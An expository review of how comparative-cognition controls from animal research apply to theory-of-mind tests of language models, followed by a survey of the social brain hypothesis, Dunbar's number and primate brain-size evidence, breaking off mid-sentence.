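Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), warn against two opposite mistakes. One is to miss an ability that is there. Psychologists once concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects because dogs did badly on a test in which an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs were following the container instead of the reward, and later tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects. Language models can similarly fail at adding large numbers because of how the numbers are split into tokens. Common numbers such as 100 are single tokens, but longer ones may be split in awkward places. Making a model split numbers from right to left can greatly improve its arithmetic.

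The other mistake, which people made about Clever Hans, is to infer an ability from success that has another cause. Voudouris and colleagues give image recognition as a modern example. Some programs name objects in photographs more accurately than people do, but they rely mostly on textures and patterns, and they fail when someone alters the image too slightly for a person to notice.

In false-belief research, the faux pas test probably gave a false negative for GPT-4 and a false positive for LLaMA2-70B. GPT-4 failed the questions because it avoided definite answers, and LLaMA2-70B passed them because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know.

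Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, turn the lessons of animal research into five principles:

1. Think of other explanations for a success, and run a control for each.
2. Vary the materials, so that success can't depend on one set of them.
3. Study the pattern of failures as well as the score.
4. Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about the mechanism behind it.
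5. Give the subject a fair chance to show what it can do.

Their examples show that the first two can take a lot of work. In a 1960s study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time. Controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, rather than the general rule "pick the same one". In another study, researchers needed seven sets of pictures to be sure that macaques were responding to the number of items rather than the items' size or the area they covered.

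For the fourth principle, Rane and colleagues borrow the word "functional" from biology. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. This looks like teaching, but nobody knows whether the adults represent what the pups know, so biologists can call it functional teaching. Rane and colleagues suggest the term "functional theory of mind" for a model that passes the tests by an unknown mechanism. Riemer and colleagues use the same term for adapting one's behaviour to another person, so a model could have it in one sense but not the other. The label seems fair for closed models, and would be just as fair for apes, since behaviour rules could still explain their successes.

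Rane and colleagues applied their principles to another ability, working out that A is bigger than C from A being bigger than B and B being bigger than C. GPT-4o got 97% of comparisons right when the list ranked animals by their real size, 92% when it used random strings of letters, and 78% when it ranked animals in the wrong order. They then used a version designed for testing animals, in which GPT-4o saw pairs of neighbouring words from a hidden order of seven, chose one word from each pair, and learned whether it was correct. It mastered these pairs within five trials, but on new pairs, such as the second word and the sixth, it scored 40%, about chance.

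Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability of this kind. But the feedback never states that the words have an order, so the model may have learned six separate facts without looking for an order. Pigeons and macaques succeed without being told there is one, which makes GPT-4o's failure interesting, but by the paper's own fifth principle the failure doesn't settle what GPT-4o can do. Removing language from a task removes cues, but it also means testing a language model outside its main strength.

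### What the ape controls become in a story

The contrast between knowledge and ignorance is the control that carries over most easily. Creating it for chimpanzees took screens and a rival, but a story needs only one sentence saying whether the character was watching. A story can also leave a character with no idea where an object is, in which case the model should not favour any location. Log odds near zero would show this, as would roughly equal probabilities when the model is asked to give one for each location.

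Text also lets researchers control what the subject itself knows. In a task that *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* describes, a girl puts something in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it. The story either names the new container or says only that it is a different one. The girl's belief is the same either way, so any change in the model's prediction must come from the model's own information. GPT-5 showed no such effect on this task.

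Krupenye and colleagues removed King Kong before the end of the film, and a writer can similarly have Anne put the marble in her pocket. The control works slightly differently in text. Even if the marble's real location doesn't bias a model, the word "box" still appears next to "marble", which may make "box" a more likely answer. Removing the marble weakens that link without deleting the word, so the writer also has to balance how often and in what order the story names each place.

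The film with shapes instead of actors is harder to adapt to text. Its usual counterpart is the false-photograph test, but a model that understands both beliefs and photographs should answer correctly on both, so passing both tests doesn't show whether the model treats them differently. Sahin and colleagues could learn something from the comparison only because they examined the model's internals.

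A closer match to the semicircle control would be a story in which someone carries a broom out of the room, the marble moves, and the broom is brought back. The experimenter would then measure the model's log odds for completing "The marble is now in the". The broom has no beliefs, so its absence should make no difference. If the model still shifted towards the marble's old location, it would be responding to something leaving and returning, which is how Heyes's submentalizing account explains the apes' behaviour.

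Novelty is easier to control with models than with apes during the test, but harder before it. An experimenter can start every trial in a new conversation, so a model can't learn the answers during the test, which was the worry about the bonobos' practice trials. But while psychologists can find out which experiments an ape has been in, outsiders can't check everything a commercial model has read. Rane and colleagues cite pigeons that memorised individual pictures when there were 24 of them but learned a general rule when there were up to 768. A model's training may have included any number of false-belief stories, and its score on a new one doesn't show whether it memorised those stories or learned a general rule.

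### Why the goggles test has no full counterpart

In Kano and colleagues' goggles test, apes had to apply to someone else what they had learned by looking through a screen themselves.

Suppose a story includes an invented cloth called velm. One version reads "You hold the velm over your eyes and can still see the room", and the other reads "You hold the velm over your eyes and see nothing". Sam then stands behind a velm curtain while someone moves his keys. A model could easily answer where Sam will look for them in both versions. But the quoted sentence establishes whether anyone can see through velm, so the model doesn't have to work out what Sam sees from its own experience of seeing. An ape may not do this either, but it does at least learn about the cloth by looking. A model connected to a camera would be a better subject, because its camera image would go dark behind one cloth and not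 the other.

A model reads the whole story, which gives it what Lombardi and Lenci call "omniscient knowledge". They adopt two requirements from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. A test should force the subject to distinguish its own mental state from someone else's, and no simpler process should be enough to pass it. According to *ToMChallenges* (2023), several common tests don't meet the first requirement, including the SocialIQa questions about everyday situations.

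Lombardi and Lenci's solution was to give each simulated character its own memory and run the model separately for each, so the model playing the listener doesn't automatically have access to the speaker's thoughts. This gives the model a viewpoint of sorts, but that viewpoint comes from the prompt and can change with the next one.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) comes closer to testing self-experience. The model plays "you" in a text game set in a room where objects move between containers while a teammate and opponents come and go. One player will have to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can pass, or it can tell or ask someone something, with a half-point penalty for either. It should inform a teammate who missed a change, and if the model itself has been out of the room, it should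 ask a teammate. Always choosing the same action would be right half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When the models had to act without reasoning in writing, the most recent ones did as well as people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. With written reasoning, several recent models matched people on both. The goggles test depends on a subject inferring what others see from what it has seen itself. Models that judge a teammate's knowledge well but their own badly probably don't make that inference.

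The two tasks aren't perfectly matched, though. The story describes the change that the teammate missed, but when the player is the one outside, the story ends there and the model has to infer that something may have changed. The scoring doesn't clearly favour asking either, because asking guarantees half a point while passing earns a full point if nothing has changed. Asking is the better choice only if a change is more likely than not. The human volunteers usually asked when they were supposed to, but they came from online groups interested in AI alignment and may have been unusually good at guessing what the test was for.

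Ackerman also lengthened the stories. For models that answered without reasoning, adding irrelevant events barely affected accuracy, but adding events that changed what somebody believed reduced it. This control would be hard to run with an ape, but it is useful because a model that relied on the general look of the story should not have shown this difference.

### One story in six versions

A few stories can show what each control adds. The stories put Ines and Tom in a room with a red metal box and a blue metal box.

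| Version | Story | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Ines puts a key in the red box and goes out. Tom moves it to the blue box. Ines comes back for the key. | Where will Ines look? | Red |
| Watching | Ines puts a key in the red box and sits down. She watches Tom move it to the blue box. She gets up to fetch it. | Where will Ines look? | Blue |
| Told | As in "absent", but Tom phones Ines to tell her where the key is now, and she believes him. | Where will Ines look? | Blue |
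| Clear boxes | As in "absent", but the boxes are clear plastic, and Ines looks at both before reaching for one. | Where will Ines look? | Blue |
| Other person | As in "absent", but later Tom needs the key. | Where will Tom look? | Blue |
| Photograph | Ines puts a key in the red box, photographs it there and goes out. Tom moves it to the blue box. | Where is the key in the photograph? | Red |

In all six, the blue box is the last place mentioned in the story. A second wording fixes this by having Tom move the key "to the blue box from the red one", so that the red box is mentioned last. The next table shows how four shortcuts would perform.

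| Shortcut | Absent | Watching | Told | Clear boxes | Other person | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last place mentioned, first wording | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Last place mentioned, second wording | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Original place | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Old place if anyone went out | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
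| Place where the person last saw it | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Does not apply |

With only the first wording, a model that named the last place mentioned would get four of the five belief questions right. With both wordings, it gets five out of ten. A published set of stories by Sean Trott and colleagues, which *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses, applies this idea systematically. It has 12 basic stories in 16 forms each. The character either sees the move or doesn't, the last sentence either mentions her belief or doesn't, and either place can come first and either can come last:

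12 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 passages

The watching version catches a model that always answers as if the character is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) adds a second question about the facts to address this shortcut. That isn't enough, because a model can correctly answer that the bag holds popcorn and still answer by default that Sam is mistaken about it.

The rule about where the person last saw the key does best. It fails only when Tom phones Ines, so it gets eight of the ten belief questions right across the two wordings. A benchmark that reported only the average would give it a respectable 80%, which is why Rane and colleagues want researchers to look at the pattern of failures. The four newer models that de Haan and colleagues tested did the reverse of what this rule predicts. They passed when someone told the character about the move and mostly failed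 when the containers were transparent.

Changing the rule to "where the person last saw it or heard that it was" would not save it, because the new version fails in another story. Ines comes back, shakes the red box and hears nothing. She has not seen the key and nobody has told her anything, but she should now try the blue box. A rule that covered everything she could work out from such clues would be hard to distinguish from tracking her belief about where the key is.

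Even that would not amount to a full understanding of belief. Suppose Ines sees her new neighbour put the key in his coat. She has often phoned a Dr Hale but doesn't know that he is the neighbour. Does she expect Dr Hale to have the key? The right answer is no, but a simple record of where she last saw the key would give yes, since it is in Dr Hale's coat. In a matched version, she knows who he is and the right answer is yes. Apperly and Butterfill's account of minimal mindreading predicts that apes would fail a test like this. It is much easier to write for a model than to stage for an ape, though models have read many stories about mistaken identity.

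Researchers also need to vary the question format. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models trained to reason did markedly better on theory-of-mind questions when the multiple-choice options were removed. With the options present, the models had apparently been matching their answers to them instead of working the answers out. The same models did not consistently beat models without that training, so de Haan and colleagues' more favourable results for reasoning seem less general.

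### What a test needs besides controls

If a model passed every version, that would rule out these shortcuts as explanations for its answers, but it would not establish that the test measures theory of mind. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should first specify which other abilities should correlate with the one they want to measure and which should not, then check whether scores fit that pattern. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this approach in 1955. If the scores don't fit, either the test or the theory may be at fault. Freiesleben would suspect the test first, because test design for language models is still immature.

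There is some evidence that models with higher theory-of-mind scores also do better on other tasks for which people are thought to need theory of mind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, gave 48 open models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The models' average scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted scores on speakers' meaning better than tests of general language ability did.

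The models had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that size affects nearly all benchmark scores so strongly that what looks like a shared ability may reflect little more than size. Tsvilodub and colleagues controlled for size when they compared the predictors, but they sorted the models into only three broad groups, which leaves large differences in size within each group.

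In 20 models, they also switched off the units that responded most differently to theory-of-mind stories and matched controls. This made the models worse at theory of mind and at understanding speakers, but about equally worse at entity tracking, which involves keeping track of what is where in a text and needs no theory of mind. The loss in understanding speakers was also not reliably larger than the loss in general language ability. Results on the tests are more consistent with each other than they are useful for distinguishing theory of mind from other abilities.

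*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models' rankings on 56 benchmarks, none of them specifically about theory of mind. Rankings on knowledge tests agreed with rankings on reasoning tests about as well as rankings on tests of the same ability agreed with each other. Two benchmarks were also more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they were meant to measure the same thing. Two multiple-choice tests of false belief might therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice.

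Desai and colleagues found one pair of tests whose scores clearly diverged. One measures whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. A model that refuses everything does well on the first and badly on the second. True-belief controls similarly expose a model that always answers as if the character holds a false belief, so reporting true-belief and false-belief scores separately should be more informative than combining them.

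If theory of mind is one ability, a model that is good at one part of it should be good at the others, but this often isn't the case. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. Most scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language. The median score on questions about what another person can perceive was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is strange because belief is supposed to depend on perception, although some of the perception questions require picturing a scene from another angle. *CoMMET* (2026) reports a different gap, with models scoring nearly perfectly on simple tasks but much lower when they had to explain why.

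Uneven scores are weaker evidence against models than they may seem, because people's scores are uneven too. Different versions of the false-belief test agree well in children, but Trott and colleagues cite reviews that found little agreement in people across the wider range of theory-of-mind tests (*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, 2022). Some of these tests also barely predict how people behave socially. Trott and colleagues ask whether theory of mind is a single ability. If it isn't, a model could have some of it without the rest, and one overall score would mean little for a person or a model.

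Predicting behaviour elsewhere is the hardest requirement to meet. Slater and colleagues come closest to testing it, by checking whether models could both answer questions about a belief and bring that belief about. The greater difficulty of false beliefs carried over from questions to actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of giving a character a false belief were about a sixth of its odds of giving one a true belief, and people also found false beliefs harder to create. This may be partly because deceiving someone takes more steps. However, GPT-5's answers hardly predicted which of the matching tasks it would complete. A stronger check would use models of similar size, score each version of a story like Ines's separately, and test whether those scores predict useful behaviour, such as warning a user about a danger they haven't noticed.

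## The social brain hypothesis and the evidence on brain size

Primates tend to have larger brains for their body size than other animals. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should keep them small unless larger ones bring enough benefit to make up for it. According to the social brain hypothesis, the benefit is that larger brains help primates deal with each other, which may include keeping track of what others know and want. Most of the evidence comes from comparing brain size with group size across species.

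### From lemurs to Machiavelli

Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, argued in 1966 that primate social life came before primate intelligence. The lemurs lived in groups much like those of monkeys but were far worse at learning about objects. She concluded that complex societies could develop without that kind of intelligence, and that living in them might have favoured it. Ten years later, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noted that apes in laboratories solve much harder problems than they seem to face when gathering food in the wild. He thought they needed their intelligence to deal with companions, who react to what one does, and he compared social life to chess.

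Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten called the idea "Machiavellian intelligence" in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They collected fieldworkers' reports of primates deceiving each other. In one, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root, screamed as if he had been attacked, and ate the root after his mother had chased the adult away. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) report that species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceive each other more often.

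They object, however, that this doesn't explain why primates live in groups at all. An animal that is constantly cheated would do better to leave. Antelope and deer also gather where they could exploit each other, but they don't have large brains and aren't known for scheming. In Robin Dunbar's version of the hypothesis, primates form groups mainly for protection from predators. Living close together is stressful and lowers females' fertility, so primates need alliances, grooming partners and self-control to make it bearable, and these require a large brain.

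There is some evidence that primates live in groups to avoid predators. If they did it to defend food, females in larger groups should have more young, at least until the group became crowded. If they did it to avoid predators, fertility should fall steadily as groups grow, because safety doesn't make up for the competition. *Four errors and a fallacy* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2023) reports that the data fit the second pattern.

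### Two claims under one name

The social brain hypothesis holds that social life selected for larger brains, and that brain size limits the size of the group a species can hold together. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, Dunbar (1992) found that group size rose with the relative size of the neocortex, while ecological variables did not. He suggested that the number of neocortical neurons limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can follow.

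Brain size could limit group size even if social life didn't cause brains to grow. Brains might have grown because they helped primates find fruit, and only then made larger groups possible. Or close relationships might have selected for larger brains without brain size limiting group size. Dunbar and Shultz point out that birds and mammals that live in lasting pairs have larger brains than is usual for their orders, although a pair is the smallest possible group. They find that brain size rises steadily with group size only in monkeys and apes.

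### Where the number 150 comes from

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the pattern to people. He used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain, and fitted this line to data from 36 genera of primates:

log10(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log10(neocortex ratio)

The human ratio is about 4.1, which means that the neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613, so

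log10(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × 0.613 = 2.170

and the predicted group has about 148 members. This is Dunbar's number, usually rounded to 150. Dunbar gave a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231 and acknowledged that he was extrapolating well beyond his data. The chimpanzee's ratio is about 3.2, for which the equation gives a group of 64.

Doubling the neocortex ratio multiplies the predicted group size by about ten, so small errors in the ratio change the prediction considerably. A human ratio of 3.9 would predict a group of 125, and a ratio of 4.3 would predict 174.

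A common explanation for why large groups need large brains is that relationships multiply faster than members. A group of n animals contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Fifty animals make 1,225 pairs and 150 make 11,175, so a group with three times the members has about nine times the relationships. But each animal's own relationships only go from 49 to 149. The ninefold figure matters only if an animal also has to know how the others get on with each other, for instance to avoid provoking a rival's ally.

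An animal doesn't need to follow every pair in its group. Dunbar concluded that the overload comes from relationships within the small grooming cliques that make up the larger group, not from the total number of pairs. An animal in a clique of five has ten pairs to follow, however many other cliques there are. The total number of pairs therefore suggests why a large group could be hard to manage, but it doesn't imply a particular limit on group size.

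Dunbar's number became famous partly because it seemed to match real life. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists estimates of people's social networks that average 154. In one study, the households on a person's Christmas card list had a combined average of 153.5 members, while European phone records gave 134 contacts and email records gave 250. The average is close to the prediction, but these networks are not quite equivalent to a monkey's group, because each person has a different network while the monkeys in a troop all share the same group.

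### Fruit and leaves

The first major recent challenge to the social brain hypothesis concerned why brains grew. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien writes that it began when she was a doctoral student and noticed that one study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another had found them in species where both sexes have several mates. Both sets of researchers thought their result supported the hypothesis. They had looked at different species, so she and her colleagues assembled a much larger sample.

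In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species, controlling for body size and how closely the species were related. Species that share ancestors tend to be alike, so counting them as independent cases can make a pattern look stronger than it is. Diet explained differences in brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf eaters of the same body size, according to WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains?* (2017). Spider monkeys and howler monkeys live in the same forests in groups of about ten, but spider monkeys, which travel in search of ripe fruit, have larger brains than howlers, which mostly eat leaves.

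DeCasien gives two possible reasons for the link between eating fruit and having a large brain. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more intelligence. Fruit is also richer food than leaves, so it may simply provide the energy for a large brain.

Dunbar and Shultz accept only the second. On their account, the threat of predators favours larger groups, larger groups favour larger brains, and larger brains require better food. Diet would then correlate with brain size even if finding fruit had never selected for intelligence. They think it is a mistake to put diet and group size into one regression to see which better predicts brain size, because diet is a constraint on brain growth and group size is a reason for it. They also doubt that eating fruit requires a large brain, since other mammals find their food with much smaller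 ones.

Before DeCasien's result, Dunbar (1998) had already cited the larger brains of fruit-eating primates as evidence that a mother's spare energy limits how large a brain her offspring can grow. But this argument makes the social brain hypothesis harder to test, because a correlation between brain size and group size counts as support, and a correlation with diet can be explained by the energy a social brain needs.

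The order of events in evolution could help distinguish between the two explanations. According to Dunbar and Shultz, reconstructions of family trees suggest that in carnivores and hoofed mammals, a move to social living usually came before a change in brain size. In primates, the two always seem to have changed together, so researchers can't tell which came first.

### Different data, different answers

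Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, asked whether results like these are reliable. They ran the same analysis on two primate behaviour datasets, each covering roughly a hundred species, and used the same brain volumes both times. They tried to predict brain volume from body size and five features of a species' way of life: group size, home range (the area an animal uses), diet, whether it is active by day or night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees.

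| Species included | Significant predictors, first collection | Significant predictors, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range, day or night activity | Home range |
| Only those in both collections | Diet | Home range |

The second row is more worrying, because only the figures for behaviour differed between the two analyses. Some of those figures are very uncertain. In a single population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals, but the analysis requires one number for the whole species.

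In the full collections, group size appeared in only two of the seven best combinations of predictors. It did better when Powell and colleagues used only the species in Dunbar's main source, the 1981 measurements of brain parts by Heinz Stephan and colleagues. With those species, the best combination in both collections was group size and diet. The effect of group size returned when Powell and colleagues changed the species but still used whole brains, so the choice of brain measure can't be the only reason for the disagreement, though defenders of the hypothesis could say that it concerns the neocortex rather than the whole brain.

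None of the five features mattered much. Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in the first collection and 73% in the second. Adding all five features raised this to 80% and 75%. Researchers are therefore arguing over a small share of the variation, which helps explain why the answer changes so easily.

Powell and colleagues also reply that if diet were only a constraint, brain size should be more closely related to diet than to home range. They found the opposite. Dunbar and Shultz rely on path analysis, which arranges correlations into a chain of causes and checks how well the chain fits the data. Powell and colleagues answer that this method can't discover causes, because the researcher has to propose them first. This is a fair objection to both sides, since nobody can test how primates would have evolved with different food.

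### Is group size the right measure?

Dunbar and Shultz call group size a "sloppy proxy" for the work of maintaining close relationships, which is what the hypothesis is about. Group size is also difficult to measure. Most databases list orang-utans as solitary because they usually forage alone, but fieldworkers have found communities of about 14 that know and tolerate each other. The figure for hamadryas baboons can change tenfold depending on which level is counted, because they live in harems of 5 to 15, which belong to clans of 30 to 50, which form bands of 100 to 150.

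Dunbar and Shultz point out that a group size of 14 puts orang-utans exactly where their neocortex size predicts, while a group size of one puts them far from it. They treat this as a sign that 14 is right. The evidence would be stronger if they had decided how to count groups without looking at brain size, because anyone who can choose among several levels of grouping will often find one that fits. Powell and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by counting the animals that regularly come together, including to sleep, and still found little effect of group size.

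The answer also depends on the brain measure. Dunbar and Shultz think that what an animal can do depends on the absolute size of its neocortex, and that correcting for body size therefore tests the wrong thing. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour tended to be associated with absolute brain size and measures of the neocortex, while diet tended to be associated with brain size relative to the body. Some of the apparent contradictions may therefore come from researchers using different brain measures.

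### How uncertain is Dunbar's number?

DeCasien and Powell tried to predict brain size from ways of life, so their results bear mainly on why brains grew. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) tested the supposed limit on human group size by repeating Dunbar's calculation with more species and two methods that account for shared ancestry.

| Method | Brain measure | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
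|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Neocortex, with rest of brain as a separate predictor | 69.2 | 3.8 to 292.0 |
| Bayesian | Neocortex ratio | 108.6 | 4.6 to 520.0 |
| Bayesian | Whole brain, with body weight | 79.8 | 4.1 to 329.9 |
| Least squares | Neocortex, with rest of brain as a separate predictor | 16.4 | 2.1 to 127.7 |
| Least squares | Neocortex ratio | 42.0 | 5.2 to 336.3 |
| Least squares | Whole brain, with body weight | 23.6 | 3.2 to 175.6 |

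Lindenfors and colleagues consider the first row the best test. Its interval runs from the size of a small family to that of a large village, so it includes 150 but is too wide to support it. They note that all these figures, like Dunbar's original one, are predictions of average group size, not maximum size. They mention that the Swedish tax authority had reorganised its offices to keep them under 150 people, although a limit of 150 relationships would also have to include the staff's friends and family outside work.

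Dunbar and Shultz reply in part that a single line shouldn't be fitted to all primates. They sort species into four "grades", each with its own parallel line. At a given brain size, species in one grade live in larger groups than species in another. If the grades are real, a single line will be too shallow and make group size look less important than it is, which they say happened in both DeCasien's and Powell's analyses. When Dunbar and Shultz fit a single line to their own data, it predicts human groups of 82 or 139, depending on how they fit it. The line for the grade that includes the apes predicts 152.

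The grades' close fit to the data adds little evidence that they are real, because sorting species into bands would improve the fit even if the grades didn't exist. In one set of brain data, the grades raise the share of variation explained from 45% to about 92%. If the points were scattered at random around a single line in a bell curve, cutting the scatter into the four best bands would raise the figure to roughly 90%. Dunbar and Shultz did find four grades in five sets of brain data, which is some evidence that the grades are real.

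They also say that researchers have used the ape line in all similar calculations since 1993. That can't be true of the calculation that made the number famous, which used a slope of 3.389 rather than the ape line's 5.11.

The reply also discusses the two intervals that a regression gives. The narrow one shows where the line itself probably lies, and the wide one shows where a new case might fall. Dunbar and Shultz argue that the narrow interval is right for the human average and that the wide one covers the variation between individual people. For their single line, the narrow interval runs from 55 to 120 and the wide one from 26 to 251.

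This misreads the data, because each point in the regression is already the average for a species. The scatter around the line therefore shows how species' averages vary, and the human average could fall as far from the line as any other. So the wide interval is the right one, and Lindenfors and colleagues are right that the regression can't establish a figure near 150. Even the narrow interval for the ape line runs from 71 to 195.

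People still don't have time to keep up an unlimited number of friendships, and surveys of Christmas cards and phone calls are evidence of a limit whether or not the regression of primate group size on brain size is reliable. But Lindenfors and colleagues cite other surveys that give very different numbers. They also quote a critique by Jan de Ruiter and colleagues, who argue that culture helps people manage more relationships than their brains could handle unaided. A person can use a stranger's job title or uniform to work out how to treat them, which baboons can't do.

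### Growing a brain in a computer

Comparisons between living species provide little evidence about why human brains in particular became so large. In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead used a mathematical model in which a growing individual divides its energy between brain, body and reproduction. A larger brain lets it learn more skills, which help it get energy. They varied the kinds of challenge these skills had to meet and compared the brains and bodies that evolved in the model with real human ones.

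The model's best match came from a mixture of 60% ecological challenges that individuals faced alone, 30% ecological challenges that they faced together and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which the Machiavellian version emphasises, was unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on each other's skills instead of spending energy on their own. This is evidence against the idea that every kind of social demand favours a larger brain. But the result depends on how the model converts skills into energy, and the model leaves out much of what Dunbar means by social demands, such as holding a group together against predators.

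González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, presents a model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species. In it, selection doesn't favour larger brains directly. Brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with egg-producing follicles that mature late, and that correlation arises when individuals face a difficult environment and knowledge seems to build up over generations. If this is right, it is a mistake to ask what large brains were selected for. Social life still matters, because knowledge can build up only if individuals learn from each other. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, recommend testing hypotheses this way in general, by writing each one as a model that predicts how brains and bodies should have changed and keeping the models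 that match the data.

### Where the dispute stands

In primates, diet and social life both now seem to have influenced brain size. *Why big brains?* (2021) found diet in all its best models, but also linked whole-brain size to two measures of sociality. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used the largest sample of brain and body sizes then available and concluded that diet and sociality both had an influence.

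Other researchers study brain regions separately. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) reports that both ecological and social variables matter, but to different degrees in different regions at the front of the brain. Powell and colleagues had given a good reason for this approach. Primates active by day have relatively large visual areas and small areas for smell, so the two differences can partly cancel out in total brain size.

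Dunbar still holds that groups came first, but now gives diet a larger role. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) finds that brains grew in lineages that relied on large groups rather than large bodies for protection from predators, but that they could grow much only in species that ate more fruit. DeCasien could accept this dietary limit, but the two still disagree about whether finding the fruit was itself a reason to have a larger brain.

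Results outside primates are mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species, which avoids many of the problems of comparing species as different as lemurs and gorillas. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) finds no such support in octopuses, squid and their relatives. Large brains can therefore evolve for reasons other than social life, but the cephalopod evidence doesn't establish why they evolved in primates.

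The evidence therefore still supports the idea that social life helped to enlarge primate brains, as one cause among several. There is much less support for the idea that the brain limits human groups to about 150 people. The theory behind both ideas is also incomplete. Roberts and Roberts (2025), in *How can we use social network analysis*, accept that primate group size is strongly correlated with brain size, but say that researchers still don't understand what makes a larger group more socially complex than a smaller one. For example, a group of fifty monkeys that each have two close companions may be easier for its members to keep track of than a group of ten that keep changing allies.

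## Whether bigger brains and bigger groups go with better theory of mind

If primates evolved large brains to deal with each other, species with larger brains or larger groups should be better at working out what others see, know and want. Testing this means giving many species the same social test, because brain volume and group size don't measure what an animal understands. But few tests suit both a lemur and a chimpanzee. Hirashima and Igarashi (2022) say this shortage is why no one had tested the prediction directly across primates, although two experiments had come close to doing so by then.

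### Outguessing a zookeeper

*Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017) compared chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, two species of macaque, sooty mangabeys and ring-tailed lemurs, with four to nine animals of each. A familiar keeper hid a piece of food in one hand, and the animal got it by touching or pointing to that hand. The full experiment took twelve daily sessions of 60 trials. An assistant typed each choice into a laptop, and one of three programs chose the hand for the next trial.

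| Program | How it chose a hand | How the animals did |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Used one hand 65% of the time, whatever the animal did | Better than chance |
| Tracker | Worked out which hand the animal was likely to pick, and used the other | Worse than chance |
| Mind-reader | Assumed that the animal was trying to predict the keeper, and tried to stay a step ahead | Worse than chance |

Human adults in an earlier experiment beat both the tracker and the mind-reader. Among the animals, species with larger brains got less food overall. This seems to count against the idea that they understand others better, though a clever player can also lose by assuming the game is cooperative. An ape that thinks its keeper wants to feed it has a reason to keep choosing the same hand, so that the keeper knows where to put the food, and the tracker can easily exploit this.

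Devaine and colleagues therefore fitted ten models of learning to each animal's choices. Six of the models take account of what the opponent is trying to do, unlike the other four, which include "stay with a hand that won and switch after a loss". The estimated probability that a species was using one of those six ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees. This probability rose with brain volume (r = 0.75) but not with group size (r = −0.22).

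Devaine and colleagues conclude that theory of mind depends mainly on general mental capacity, and that living in large groups did not cause it to evolve. Seven species are too few to settle this. The published p-value for brain volume, 0.03, is consistent with a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.05. The correlation with group size was −0.22, but with only seven species, that is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.6, so the experiment could have missed a large effect. The larger-brained species are also all apes, and the smaller-brained ones are all monkeys and lemurs, so the two sets differ in much besides brain size.

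The model that best fitted the apes also involves very little mind-reading. It is called influence learning, and in outline it works like this:

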